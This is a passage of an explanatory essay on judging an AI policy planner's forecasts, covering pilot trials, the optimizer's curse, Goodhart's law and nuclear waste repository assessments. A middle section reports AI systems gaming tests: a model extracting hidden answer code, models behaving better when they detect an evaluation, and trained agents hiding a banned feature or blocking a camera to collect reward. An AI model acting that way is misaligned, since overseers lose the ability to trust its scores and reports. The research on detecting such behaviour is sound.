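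Adjusted for the schools' earlier results, scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's group and by 0.02 in the government's. This difference was only marginally significant, and it almost disappeared without the adjustment (0.15 against 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the government's group runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, so it includes a gain as large as the charity's.

Part of the gap may come from poor administration. Salaries arrived about three months late in the government's group and two months late in the charity's, and schools with longer delays improved less. Such delays could have occurred in a government programme of any size.

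The politics of hiring at national scale also mattered. In October 2010, four months into the trial, political pressure led the government to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, sued and eventually called a strike. The teachers in the trial were not part of this dispute, but 38% of those in the government's group felt that the union represented them, compared with 15% in the charity's. Teachers who expect a permanent job whatever happens have less reason to worry about renewal, so, as in the Lucas critique, their behaviour depended on the policy they expected.

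Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash explains about half of the gap. They compared schools that had more contact with the dispute to schools that had less, but this contact was not randomly assigned, so the schools may have differed in other ways. Still, a pilot of a few dozen teachers would hardly have provoked a national strike, so an ordinary small trial could not have measured the effect.

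The trial also tested different versions of the programme. In the government's group, the best results came from combining higher pay, hiring by district officials and training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations with this combination, though only four schools had it. A successful pilot is weak support for an expansion that drops a part that may have made the pilot work, and the national programme left out the training.

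### California's search for teachers

A policy large enough to change prices, wages or the supply of workers has what economists call *general-equilibrium effects*, which are one kind of systemic effect. California's class-size programme is a well-measured case. In the 1980s, Tennessee's STAR experiment had randomly assigned pupils to smaller or larger classes. Kindergarten pupils in classes with about seven fewer children scored 0.20 standard deviations higher. Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, notes that state laws on class size were particularly popular after the experiment. But STAR couldn't show who would teach the extra classes if a whole state made its classes smaller.

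In 1996 California began cutting kindergarten to third-grade classes from about 30 pupils to 20, which cost more than $1 billion a year. The programme created 25,000 teaching posts in its first two years, and many went to people who had never taught or lacked full certification. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) compared grades and years within the same schools to separate the effect of smaller classes from the effect of new teachers.

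They found that having ten fewer pupils in a class raised scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07. A child who moved into a smaller class with a first-year teacher therefore gained almost nothing on average. But most children didn't get a first-year teacher, so the loss across the state was much smaller. The table shows the estimated effects on maths scores, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

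| Source of the change in maths scores | By 1997 | By 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +0.126 | +0.172 |
| Less experienced teachers | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Fewer fully certified teachers | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Total | +0.116 | +0.167 |

Less experienced and less qualified teachers reduced the early benefit in maths by about 8%, and by about 13% in schools where most pupils were poor and Black or Hispanic. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, reported larger losses, which in some cases cancelled the whole benefit in schools with mostly Black pupils. The later estimates don't support that stronger claim.

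California had no statewide tests until the 1997–98 school year, so nobody can compare scores directly with those from before the programme. Experience and certification explain little of the difference between good and bad teachers. Jepsen and Rivkin therefore checked whether years with more hiring brought in worse teachers, and found no clear evidence that they did.

The preschool programme could draw teachers away from primary schools in the same way. California's experience suggests that such a loss can be real but too small to cancel out the policy's benefits. Some of the harm there was also temporary. By 2001, the share of second- to fourth-grade teachers in their first year had fallen to 6%, from 12% in 1997, and the total benefit had grown. A government with strict early thresholds might have withdrawn the policy in its worst years, just before it improved.

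Teachers' moves can also distort the comparison in a staggered rollout. Some early estimates for California used fifth-graders as the comparison group because their classes stayed large. But teachers could have left fifth grade for the new small classes. If they did, fifth-grade scores would have fallen, making the programme look better than it was. Similarly, preschools in the districts that open first could recruit teachers from districts still waiting. Children in the waiting districts would then do worse, and officials would credit the difference to preschool.

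### When withdrawal is possible only on paper

Kenya's 18,000 teachers began on non-renewable two-year contracts, so in principle the government could end the programme by letting the contracts expire. But in September 2011, less than a year after the hiring, it gave in to the strike and agreed to make all the teachers permanent civil servants.

Once a preschool programme is running, many people have reasons to resist ending it. Staff will want to keep their jobs. Parents will have taken work that depends on the free places, and private nurseries may have closed. Some spending also can't be recovered. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners can't readily convert to another use. A building fitted with child-sized toilets and sinks is also hard to convert.

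The earlier example shows how much the cost of withdrawal matters. Suppose the government starts nationally at once, learns after three years whether the policy is good, and can withdraw from a bad one at a cost of *R*. If a tenth of the harm has occurred by then, a bad policy costs 12 + *R* instead of 120, and acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (12 + *R*) = 55.2 − 0.4*R*

If withdrawing the policy loses nothing (*R* = 0), acting now is worth 55.2, more than the 49 from a perfect pilot. The pilot is better when *R* exceeds 15.5. When *R* reaches 108, withdrawing loses as much as the remaining harm would, and the value of acting now falls back to 12.

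A minister who promises that the government can always close the preschools assumes that *R* will stay near zero. A better estimate would include redundancy pay, unusable buildings and the cost to parents who lose childcare, and would rise with each year of operation. Britain paid £467 million to end its probation contracts early, and those contracts covered far fewer people than universal preschool would. The formula also requires that the government can tell whether the policy is working, which is difficult if every district starts at once because there is no comparison group.

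### The cost of waiting

Delaying a full rollout can also do permanent harm. If the 40 pilot districts have about a tenth of the country's children, more than a million children elsewhere will turn four without a free preschool place during a three-year pilot. If preschool works, those children will never get its benefits.

A useful pilot can still justify a considerable delay. In the example, a perfect pilot is better than acting now as long as waiting loses less than about 72% of the policy's effects. For a pilot that is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 38%. In an epidemic, a government could exceed either limit by waiting a few weeks. Inaction may also be the irreversible choice, as when a species will die out unless someone protects its habitat this year.

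Other policies can't be tried on a small scale. Half a sea barrier protects nobody, and a country can't test a new currency by giving it to one household in fifty. A small pilot also couldn't test Link 6, on whether wages hold when whole cohorts gain, because it wouldn't change how employers set pay.

### Larger trials and cheaper exits

Governments can reduce some of these problems by randomising whole regions instead of individual children. Every four-year-old in the chosen regions would get a place, and the other regions would wait. The trial would then include local reactions, such as primary schools losing teachers. Officials could also vary the share of children who get places, from a quarter in some regions to all in others. If the benefit per child fell as the share rose, officials would have direct evidence of a systemic effect.

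This works best for effects that are large and arrive early. Suppose average pay at 30 differs between regions by about 3% for reasons unrelated to preschool. With ten regions in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of 3% × √(2/10), or 1.3%. The minimum figures in the planner's links imply that preschool raises average pay by only 0.3%. To cut the typical chance difference to half that effect, or 0.15%, the trial would need 800 regions in each group. A shortage of experienced teachers would be much easier to detect, since the share of California's teachers who were in their first year was about twice as high in 1997 as in 2001.

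The regions must also be separate labor markets. If graduates move to the capital, or large employers pay the same everywhere, wages in the preschool regions won't show what would happen nationally. Bold and colleagues instead placed their experiment inside a reform that was already becoming national. The experiment exposed a political reaction that a separate pilot would have missed, but only after the government had committed to the reform.

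A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless parliament renews it, so supporters of a failing programme have to win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. The date matters, because a five-year clause would expire when officials knew about school-entry scores but nothing about pay. The clause also doesn't weaken the people who would lose from withdrawal. Kenya's two-year contracts were a similar device, and they didn't survive a strike.

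For that reason, some of the money should go into an exit fund before the programme starts. It could pay for retraining staff, converting buildings and helping parents find other childcare. The fund would compensate the people most likely to block withdrawal, although it wouldn't reduce the total cost to society. Leasing classrooms instead of building them would reduce that cost. Temporary contracts for teachers would too, but they might attract less experienced staff and so weaken the programme the government is trying to test.

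An exit fund also makes the government estimate *R* before anyone depends on the programme. If the cabinet won't set that money aside, it should treat preschool as irreversible when deciding whether to run a pilot first.

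## How selecting and training the planner on the tests weakens them

The checks described so far are designed for a fixed planner, but a ministry will pick the policy with the best forecast, and a developer will sell the version of the planner with the best scores. Once people use a test to decide which policy or planner to keep, a good result becomes weaker evidence, even if everyone is honest.

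### The policy that looks best

Suppose the planner estimates the net benefit of 100 policies and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose also that all 100 are equally good, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average, because it is the estimate with the largest positive error. If the standard deviation is $4 billion, a policy worth nothing will appear to be worth about $10 billion.

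*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the tendency of the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The figure rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 3.2 with a thousand. A planner that chooses among thousands of draft policies therefore overstates the value of its choice more than a ministry that compares three.

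The options don't have to be equally good. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Call the chosen option *c* and the truly best one *b*. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so V_c ≥ V_b, and the best has the highest true value, so μ_b ≥ μ_c. Therefore

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left side, the overstatement, averages zero or more. Real differences between the options reduce it, but slowly. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and still overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper printed this figure as 0.22, and a later correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the error to a faulty simulation.

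The curse is smaller when the policies share part of their error, because shared error doesn't change which policy looks best, though it remains in every estimate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the 2.5 falls to about 1.8.

Most of the overstatement comes from the links nobody can check. Suppose surveys and trials have reduced the typical error from the checkable links to $1 billion, while the uncheckable links add an independent error of typically $3 billion. The total error is then typically √(1² + 3²), or $3.2 billion, and the best-looking of 100 equally good policies is overstated by about $7.9 billion. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance, so about $7.1 billion comes from the uncheckable links. Officials who recheck the surveys and trials would find little wrong, because the checkable links account for only $0.8 billion.

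The optimizer's curse can also change which policy ranks first when some estimates are less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal explains that one option may look better than another only because its estimate is more uncertain. A policy with a 26-year horizon has this advantage over one whose effects officials can measure in two years.

### Correcting the winning estimate

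Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior distribution for the policy's value. If the prior and the errors are both normal,

corrected value = *m* + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − *m*)

*m* is the average value of such policies, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The larger σ is, the closer the corrected value is to the average. The table compares preschool with a home insulation programme. Its figures are invented, are in billions of dollars, and assume that the average policy is worth nothing.

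| | Insulation | Preschool |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's estimate | 8 | 12 |
| Typical error (σ) | 3 | 10 |
| Corrected value if true values vary little (τ = 5) | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Corrected value if true values vary a lot (τ = 20) | 7.8 | 9.6 |

Which policy is better depends on τ. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) accepts that the correction removes the curse but asks where the probability distributions come from. To estimate τ for thirty-year policies, a ministry would need the long-run results of many past ones, which it doesn't have. But leaving the estimates uncorrected isn't neutral either, because it amounts to assuming that τ is infinite. A rough prior based on shorter programmes is probably better than making that assumption.

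Ben-Haim's alternative starts with the lowest acceptable result and calculates how far off each option's estimate could be before the option misses it. To still break even, insulation's estimate can be off by 2.7 times its typical error, and preschool's by only 1.2 times. If the cabinet needs at least $10 billion, only preschool's estimate is high enough. This method requires no prior, but someone still has to estimate the typical error, and for link 6, on whether wages hold when whole cohorts gain, that is a guess.

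### Many versions and one history

A developer can run into the same problem with backtests. David Bailey and colleagues have studied *backtest overfitting* in finance, where people try many investment strategies on the same past prices and keep the one that did best.

Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of the planner on 17 independent historical cases, about as many as twenty countries provide, and each version independently has a 60% chance of getting any case right. An average version gets about ten right. The best of the 100 typically gets about 15, a score that a single version would have a 1% chance of reaching. That best version still has only a 60% chance of getting each new case right. Real versions resemble one another, so the best score would be inflated less. Even so, a score of 15 out of 17 means little unless the developer also reports how many versions it tried.

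Officials could keep some cases back for a final test. If they keep back five of the 17 and the planner gets all five right, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%. The five also stop being a fresh test if the developer sees the result, adjusts the planner and tries again.

### When the measure becomes the target

When developers select a model by its test results, they favour versions whose errors happen to make them look better on the tests, whereas training can teach a model to make such errors. In *reinforcement learning*, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They can't wait until the 2050s to score advice on preschool, so they have to reward something they can measure sooner, such as school-entry scores in simulated or real programmes.

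Suppose preschools have 20 hours a year to divide between teaching lasting skills and practicing for the entry test. An hour on skills raises the entry score by 0.01 standard deviations and pay at age 30 by 0.1%. An hour of practice raises the score by 0.03 standard deviations but doesn't affect pay. Past preschools did no test practice, so in the old records a score one standard deviation higher goes with 10% more pay.

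| Use of the 20 hours | Rise in entry score | Pay gain predicted from old records | True pay gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on skills | 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| All on test practice | 0.6 | 6% | 0% |

A planner trained to raise entry scores will learn to recommend test practice. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Suppose we estimate the average of a goal G among cases with a given value of a measure M, while nobody is trying to raise M. That average may not hold among cases where someone has raised M to that value. The problem doesn't arise when the only way to raise M is to achieve G.

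A surrogate outcome can pass every test on old data but fail once developers train a planner on it. The same applies to consistency checks and debates if developers reward the planner for doing well in them.

### Evidence that current systems exploit tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

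| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It also found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A clean result from a planner trained against its examiners would be similarly hard to interpret.

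Models can also often tell a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores measure how well models can recognise tests, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

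*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The purpose the models inferred for the test seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61% of attempts in which they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, and in 23% of those in which they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose did. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

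Being told about a test may affect some newer models more than older ones. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and described the results as tentative. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, the rates were 57% and 53%. Anthropic's own audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 linked evaluation awareness to one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how those choices changed.

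These studies are about safety and cheating, and none measured policy forecasts. But they show that evaluation awareness, like leakage, can make a score too low as well as too high. A forecasting question with an exact due date probably looks like a test, while a request for a preschool budget does not. If the planner is careful with the forecasting question and careless with the budget request, its forecasting record will overstate the quality of its advice.

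### Rewarding each step instead of the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way of training that removes some of the incentive to exploit a measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn an early step whose only use is to make a later score easier to obtain. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step by itself:

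reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, without seeing its results. The model can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer who understands why each step helps.

The researchers compared the two methods in three small experiments, the first two with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- In a programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned rewards for valid tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
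- In a lending task, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. After ordinary training, the summaries never mentioned nationality, but changing it still changed the decisions. After training with MONA, it didn't.
- In a simple grid world, a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. Programs trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. The MONA version did not.

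In the lending task, the researchers also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Approval has to come from the overseer's prediction, because a reward based on results also rewards manipulating them.

For preschool, economists could approve or reject each step of the planner's work, such as its choice of studies or its wage curve, without rewarding it for higher entry scores. This would remove the planner's incentive to set up a later measure in its own favour. It would still have an incentive to make each step look good to the economists, and MONA does not protect against a single misleading step.

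The result also depends on how well the economists can see ahead. If they wrongly believe that wages will hold in the 2050s, they will approve steps that assume it, and the planner will learn their mistake. In the grid world, the method tolerated some random error in the approval, but with more error the program had to be trained over a longer horizon to perform well, which made exploitation more likely. A mistake that most economists share is not random, so the method may not tolerate it as well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may give up good strategies that people can't understand in advance. A government might want an AI planner because it could see something about the 2050s that economists can't, and this training would discourage it from saying so.

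### Tests that hold up better

Training on a test isn't always harmful. OpenAI reports that improving a model on tests built from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. But OpenAI could check whether the improvement carried over by observing the model in use, whereas a ministry can't yet observe how a planner's advice would affect wages in the 2050s.

Sealed questions are harder to exploit. With unpublished preschool trials, officials could keep both the questions and the answers from the developer, and record which version of the planner they are testing before unsealing either. Farquhar and colleagues held back tests in a similar way, and those tests exposed programs that looked good only by the training reward.

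A sealed test still loses value when people use its results to choose a planner. Suppose a useless planner has a 5% chance of passing, and 20 companies each submit one. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the ministry will want to buy a planner that passed. It could give that planner a second sealed test, but if it kept doing this it would soon run out of unpublished trials. Developers would also learn what kind of question to expect.

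The people who choose the checks should be independent of the developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and reward hacking. Transluce is one of four outside groups with such agreements. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, another of the four, to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR disclosed that, in the June evaluation, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR changed none of its conclusions.

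In a preschool pilot, officials could randomly choose which skills to test at age seven after the programme's design is final. Neither the planner nor the staff could then prepare children for particular questions. The planner could still favour effects that show up by age seven over those that matter at 30. Officials also have no answer for link 6 that they could seal.

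## How the grounds combine when a nuclear waste repository is approved

No single check can establish whether preschool will repay its cost, but several imperfect checks together might convince the cabinet. Suppose the cabinet starts with even odds that the recommendation is right and runs four checks, such as a trial, short-run forecasts, a backtest and a replication. Each check has a 75% chance of a favourable result if the recommendation is right and a 25% chance if it is wrong, so a favourable result triples the odds that it is right.

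If the checks are independent, four favourable results that each triple the odds multiply them by 81. Starting from even odds, the chance that the recommendation is right rises to 81/82, about 99%. If all four checks rest on the same assumption and the last three add nothing to the first, the odds are only 3 to 1, a 75% chance.

Most real cases are less tidy. Suppose the checks are independent as long as employers in the 2050s value schooling as employers did in the past. If that assumption fails, suppose every check comes out favourable anyway, because all of them use evidence from the past. With *a* as the chance that the assumption holds, *n* favourable results multiply the odds by

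(*a* × 0.75ⁿ + 1 − *a*) / (*a* × 0.25ⁿ + 1 − *a*)

| Chance that the shared assumption fails | Chance the recommendation is right after 4 favourable checks | After 10 favourable checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 96% | 87% |
| 5% | 87% | 67% |
| 10% | 79% | 60% |

If there is any real chance that the checks share a flaw, ten favourable results are weaker evidence than four. Even a correct recommendation would pass all ten working checks only about 6% of the time, so a perfect score suggests that the checks would have passed the recommendation whether or not it was correct.

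### Writing down what the checks share

Engineers use an *assurance case* to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It sets out each claim, the evidence for it, the argument that connects the two, and any doubts that remain. For preschool, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner judges wage effects well | Its forecasts of unpublished trials | The same skill works for the 2050s | Employers may value schooling differently |
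| Its method would have worked before | A backtest from 1975 | Employers will react as they did then | Employers may value schooling differently |
| Early gains will raise pay | Entry scores and old tax records | Scores will still go with pay | Employers may value schooling differently |

Because entries repeat in the last column, the cabinet should not multiply the three results together as if they were independent. The repetition also shows where new evidence would help most.

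An assurance case can't include a doubt that nobody has thought of, and the people who write it may look only for evidence that supports its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, did not identify the danger. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

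### Deciding about the next 10,000 years

Nuclear waste regulators have had to judge claims that reach much further into the future than those about preschool. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in a salt bed about 650 metres below the New Mexico desert, has received plutonium-contaminated waste from US nuclear weapons work since 1999. In 2008 the US Department of Energy applied for a licence to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste inside Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The government abandoned the project in 2010, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided whether to grant the licence.

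On 22 October 2026 Finland's government gave the company Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, a spent fuel repository more than 400 metres down in bedrock. It is the first such licence in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva can't start until the regulator, STUK, has carried out a final inspection, and the company has given no start date.

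None of these approvals required proof. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the American limits, wrote in its rules that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". An applicant must instead show a *reasonable expectation*, based on the evidence on record, that the repository will meet the limits.

| Repository | Main limit | Period |
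|---|---|---|
| WIPP | Less than a 1 in 10 chance that total releases exceed a set amount, and less than 1 in 1,000 that they exceed ten times that amount | 10,000 years |
| Yucca Mountain | 15 millirem a year for a person living nearby | First 10,000 years |
| Yucca Mountain | 100 millirem a year for the same person | From then until 1 million years |
| Onkalo | 10 millirem a year for the most exposed people | At least several thousand years, followed by limits on releases of each radioactive substance |

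A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC's review plan for Yucca Mountain centred on the risk to a "reasonably maximally exposed individual". The plan also covered groundwater and people who might dig into the repository.

EPA's original radiation limit for Yucca Mountain applied for only 10,000 years. Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in 1995 that a 10,000-year cutoff had no scientific basis. The academy thought the highest doses might come much later and that scientists could assess the site for about a million years. In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the cutoff because it conflicted with that advice. In 2008 EPA added a limit that extends to a million years.

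The court was interpreting a law, so its ruling doesn't show that anyone can predict doses a million years ahead. But the case shows how a test with a cutoff can miss harm that comes later. If canisters last 20,000 years, a repository could pass a 10,000-year test no matter how much waste escapes afterwards.

### From a list of dangers to a licence

An assessment starts with a list of features, events and processes that could affect the repository, such as faults, earthquakes and corrosion. The assessors must model each item or explain why they left it out. Under the US rules they may leave out an event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year.

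For Yucca Mountain, experts estimated the yearly chance of magma reaching the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million. This was just over the threshold, so the assessors had to model that event. The chance is about 0.017% over 10,000 years and 1.7% over a million years. With a similar list for preschool, the planner would have to explain why it had ignored the supply of teachers, but only if someone had included teacher supply on the list.

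Laboratory and field tests then check parts of the model. From December 1997, researchers heated the rock around a tunnel in Yucca Mountain for four years to see how the rock and its water would respond. Tests can also undermine one of the model's assumptions. In the 1990s, researchers found signs at the repository's depth of chlorine-36 from mid-twentieth-century nuclear weapons tests, which suggested that some water had seeped through about 300 metres of rock in roughly 50 years. Later researchers couldn't reproduce the result, and the disagreement was never fully settled.

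Tests like these last a tiny fraction of 10,000 years, so assessors also use *natural analogues*, places where a similar process has occurred naturally for much longer. At Oklo, in Gabon, uranium deposits sustained nuclear reactions about two billion years ago. Much of the resulting waste, including the plutonium, barely moved before it decayed. This shows that rock can hold nuclear waste for a very long time, but researchers can study only the deposits that survived. The result also applies to a repository only if the rock, water and chemistry are similar enough.

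The law requires such support for repositories. In *U.S. Regulatory Perspectives on Model Testing*, Hill, Munson and Ake contrast this with the rules for the models US engineers use to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear power plants. Those rules don't require extensive testing because it appears impracticable.

Published models let outsiders change the assumptions. When the Department of Energy sought approval for WIPP, EPA had the department rerun the assessment with values EPA considered better supported. The predicted releases rose by up to a factor of three but stayed well below the limits. If the model leaves out a route the waste could take, a rerun like this can't reveal it, which is one reason for outside review.

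In 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body, called the technical basis for Yucca Mountain's performance estimates "weak to moderate". The president recommended the site to Congress the following month. In Finland the judgement of the regulator, STUK, had more force because the government couldn't grant the licence without its approval. *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (STUK, 2026) reports that STUK and its outside experts had done more than 250 person-years of work on the project since 2000.

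STUK's review ran more than two years past its original deadline. One reason, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Finlandia* (2026), was that Posiva had replaced the clay in its design with another material, whose long-term effects needed checking. Evidence about the old clay applies to the new material only if the two behave alike. Posiva must update its long-term safety case within ten years to match the system it installs.

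The US rules for Yucca Mountain also required that operators be able to remove the waste for 50 years after they began putting it in. This preserves some option value, but the repository will already be sealed if a canister starts to leak after 5,000 years.

### Barriers and links

A repository can work even if part of it fails, whereas preschool repays its cost by the planner's main route only if all seven causal links hold. At Onkalo, bentonite clay surrounds the iron and copper canisters, and bedrock surrounds the clay. STUK stresses that safety doesn't depend on any single structure or material.

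Suppose a repository has three barriers, each with an 80% chance of holding, and any one of them is enough to contain the waste. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so engineers can build a reliable repository from fairly doubtful parts. A policy that needs three independent causal links to hold, each also with an 80% chance, can easily fail, because the chance that all three hold is only 51%.

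But real barriers depend on one another. At Onkalo the clay limits how much corrosive sulphide reaches the copper, so a canister may fail sooner if water washes the clay away. If there is a 5% chance that a single event, such as the melting of a future ice sheet, causes all three barriers to fail, the 99.2% falls to about 94%.

Greenpeace objects to the design's reliance on copper canisters. In dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager*, Greenpeace nuclear expert Heinz Smital warns that waste could contaminate groundwater if the canisters fail. He says that only Sweden has chosen the same approach, while other countries rely on geological barriers. A Swedish environmental court had similar doubts in 2018 and advised against approving that country's repository without more evidence about the canisters, but the government approved it in 2022. Onkalo's bedrock is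 also a barrier, so the main question is how much protection the clay and rock would give once the copper was gone. Assessors can study this by assuming that some canisters fail early and calculating the resulting dose.

### Whether anyone can validate such a model

All of these assessments use models of how water moves underground. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argue that tests can show that such a model is wrong but can never show that it is right. One of their case histories concerns bedded salt in New Mexico, the kind of rock that surrounds WIPP.

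They argue in part that different models can fit the same data. Suppose a modeller of a rain-fed aquifer chooses how much rain soaks in and how easily water moves through the rock. In a simple model, doubling both leaves the water level in every well unchanged. But the water moves twice as fast, so leaking waste would reach the nearest village in half the time. The modeller can't determine which version is correct from well measurements alone.

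*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) extends the argument to any model of an *open system*, one that things outside the model can affect. If the model is right, its output should match the data, but a match doesn't prove that the model is right. Two errors may have cancelled out, or an error too small to matter over the years with data may become large over thousands of years. The paper also cites a review of five groundwater forecasts that researchers had later compared with events. None was accurate, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed.

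Five forecasts is a small sample, and most were about aquifers rather than sealed repositories. Oreskes and colleagues also accept that laboratory tests, field tests and natural analogues can partly *confirm* a model, and that a larger and more varied set of matches between model and observation makes a flaw less likely. But a modeller who keeps adjusting the inputs until the output fits will get a match whether or not the model is right, so that match is almost no evidence for the model.

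*On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews the dispute after 30 years and includes the modellers' reply. In 1992 Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues answered that groundwater models rest on two principles nobody seriously doubts: water doesn't appear or vanish, and Darcy's law relates its flow through rock to differences in pressure. The layout and properties of the rock at a given site remain uncertain. Modellers can test their choices about these on data they didn't use to build the model, and each success justifies more confidence, though never certainty.

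Konikow and Bredehoeft replied that the word "valid" misleads the public, but they agreed that checking old predictions after a few years is useful. The US Geological Survey agreed with them about the language, and in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) it told staff to adopt terms such as "model testing" and "history matching". It also noted that changing the words doesn't alter how much confidence a model deserves.

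Regulators had a harder problem than de Marsily's modellers because they cannot wait for data from the year 12000. In *Model validation from a regulatory perspective*, staff of the NRC and its Swedish counterpart concede that nobody can compare predictions that far ahead with a repository's actual performance. They aim instead for "confidence building", which means collecting enough support for a decision. Davis, Olague and Goodrich (1991) had taken a similar position for Yucca Mountain in *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment*. Oreskes and colleagues object that Davis and colleagues began by developing a strategy for demonstrating that the site complied with the rules, which presupposes that it did.

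The objection matters because a team whose job is to build confidence has little reason to look for evidence that would undermine it. Andréassian describes a tougher approach from the hydrologist Vít Klemeš, who proposed fitting a model to wet years and testing it on dry ones, or fitting it to one river basin and testing it on another. A backtest of link 6 on a country where schooling expanded quickly would apply the same idea.

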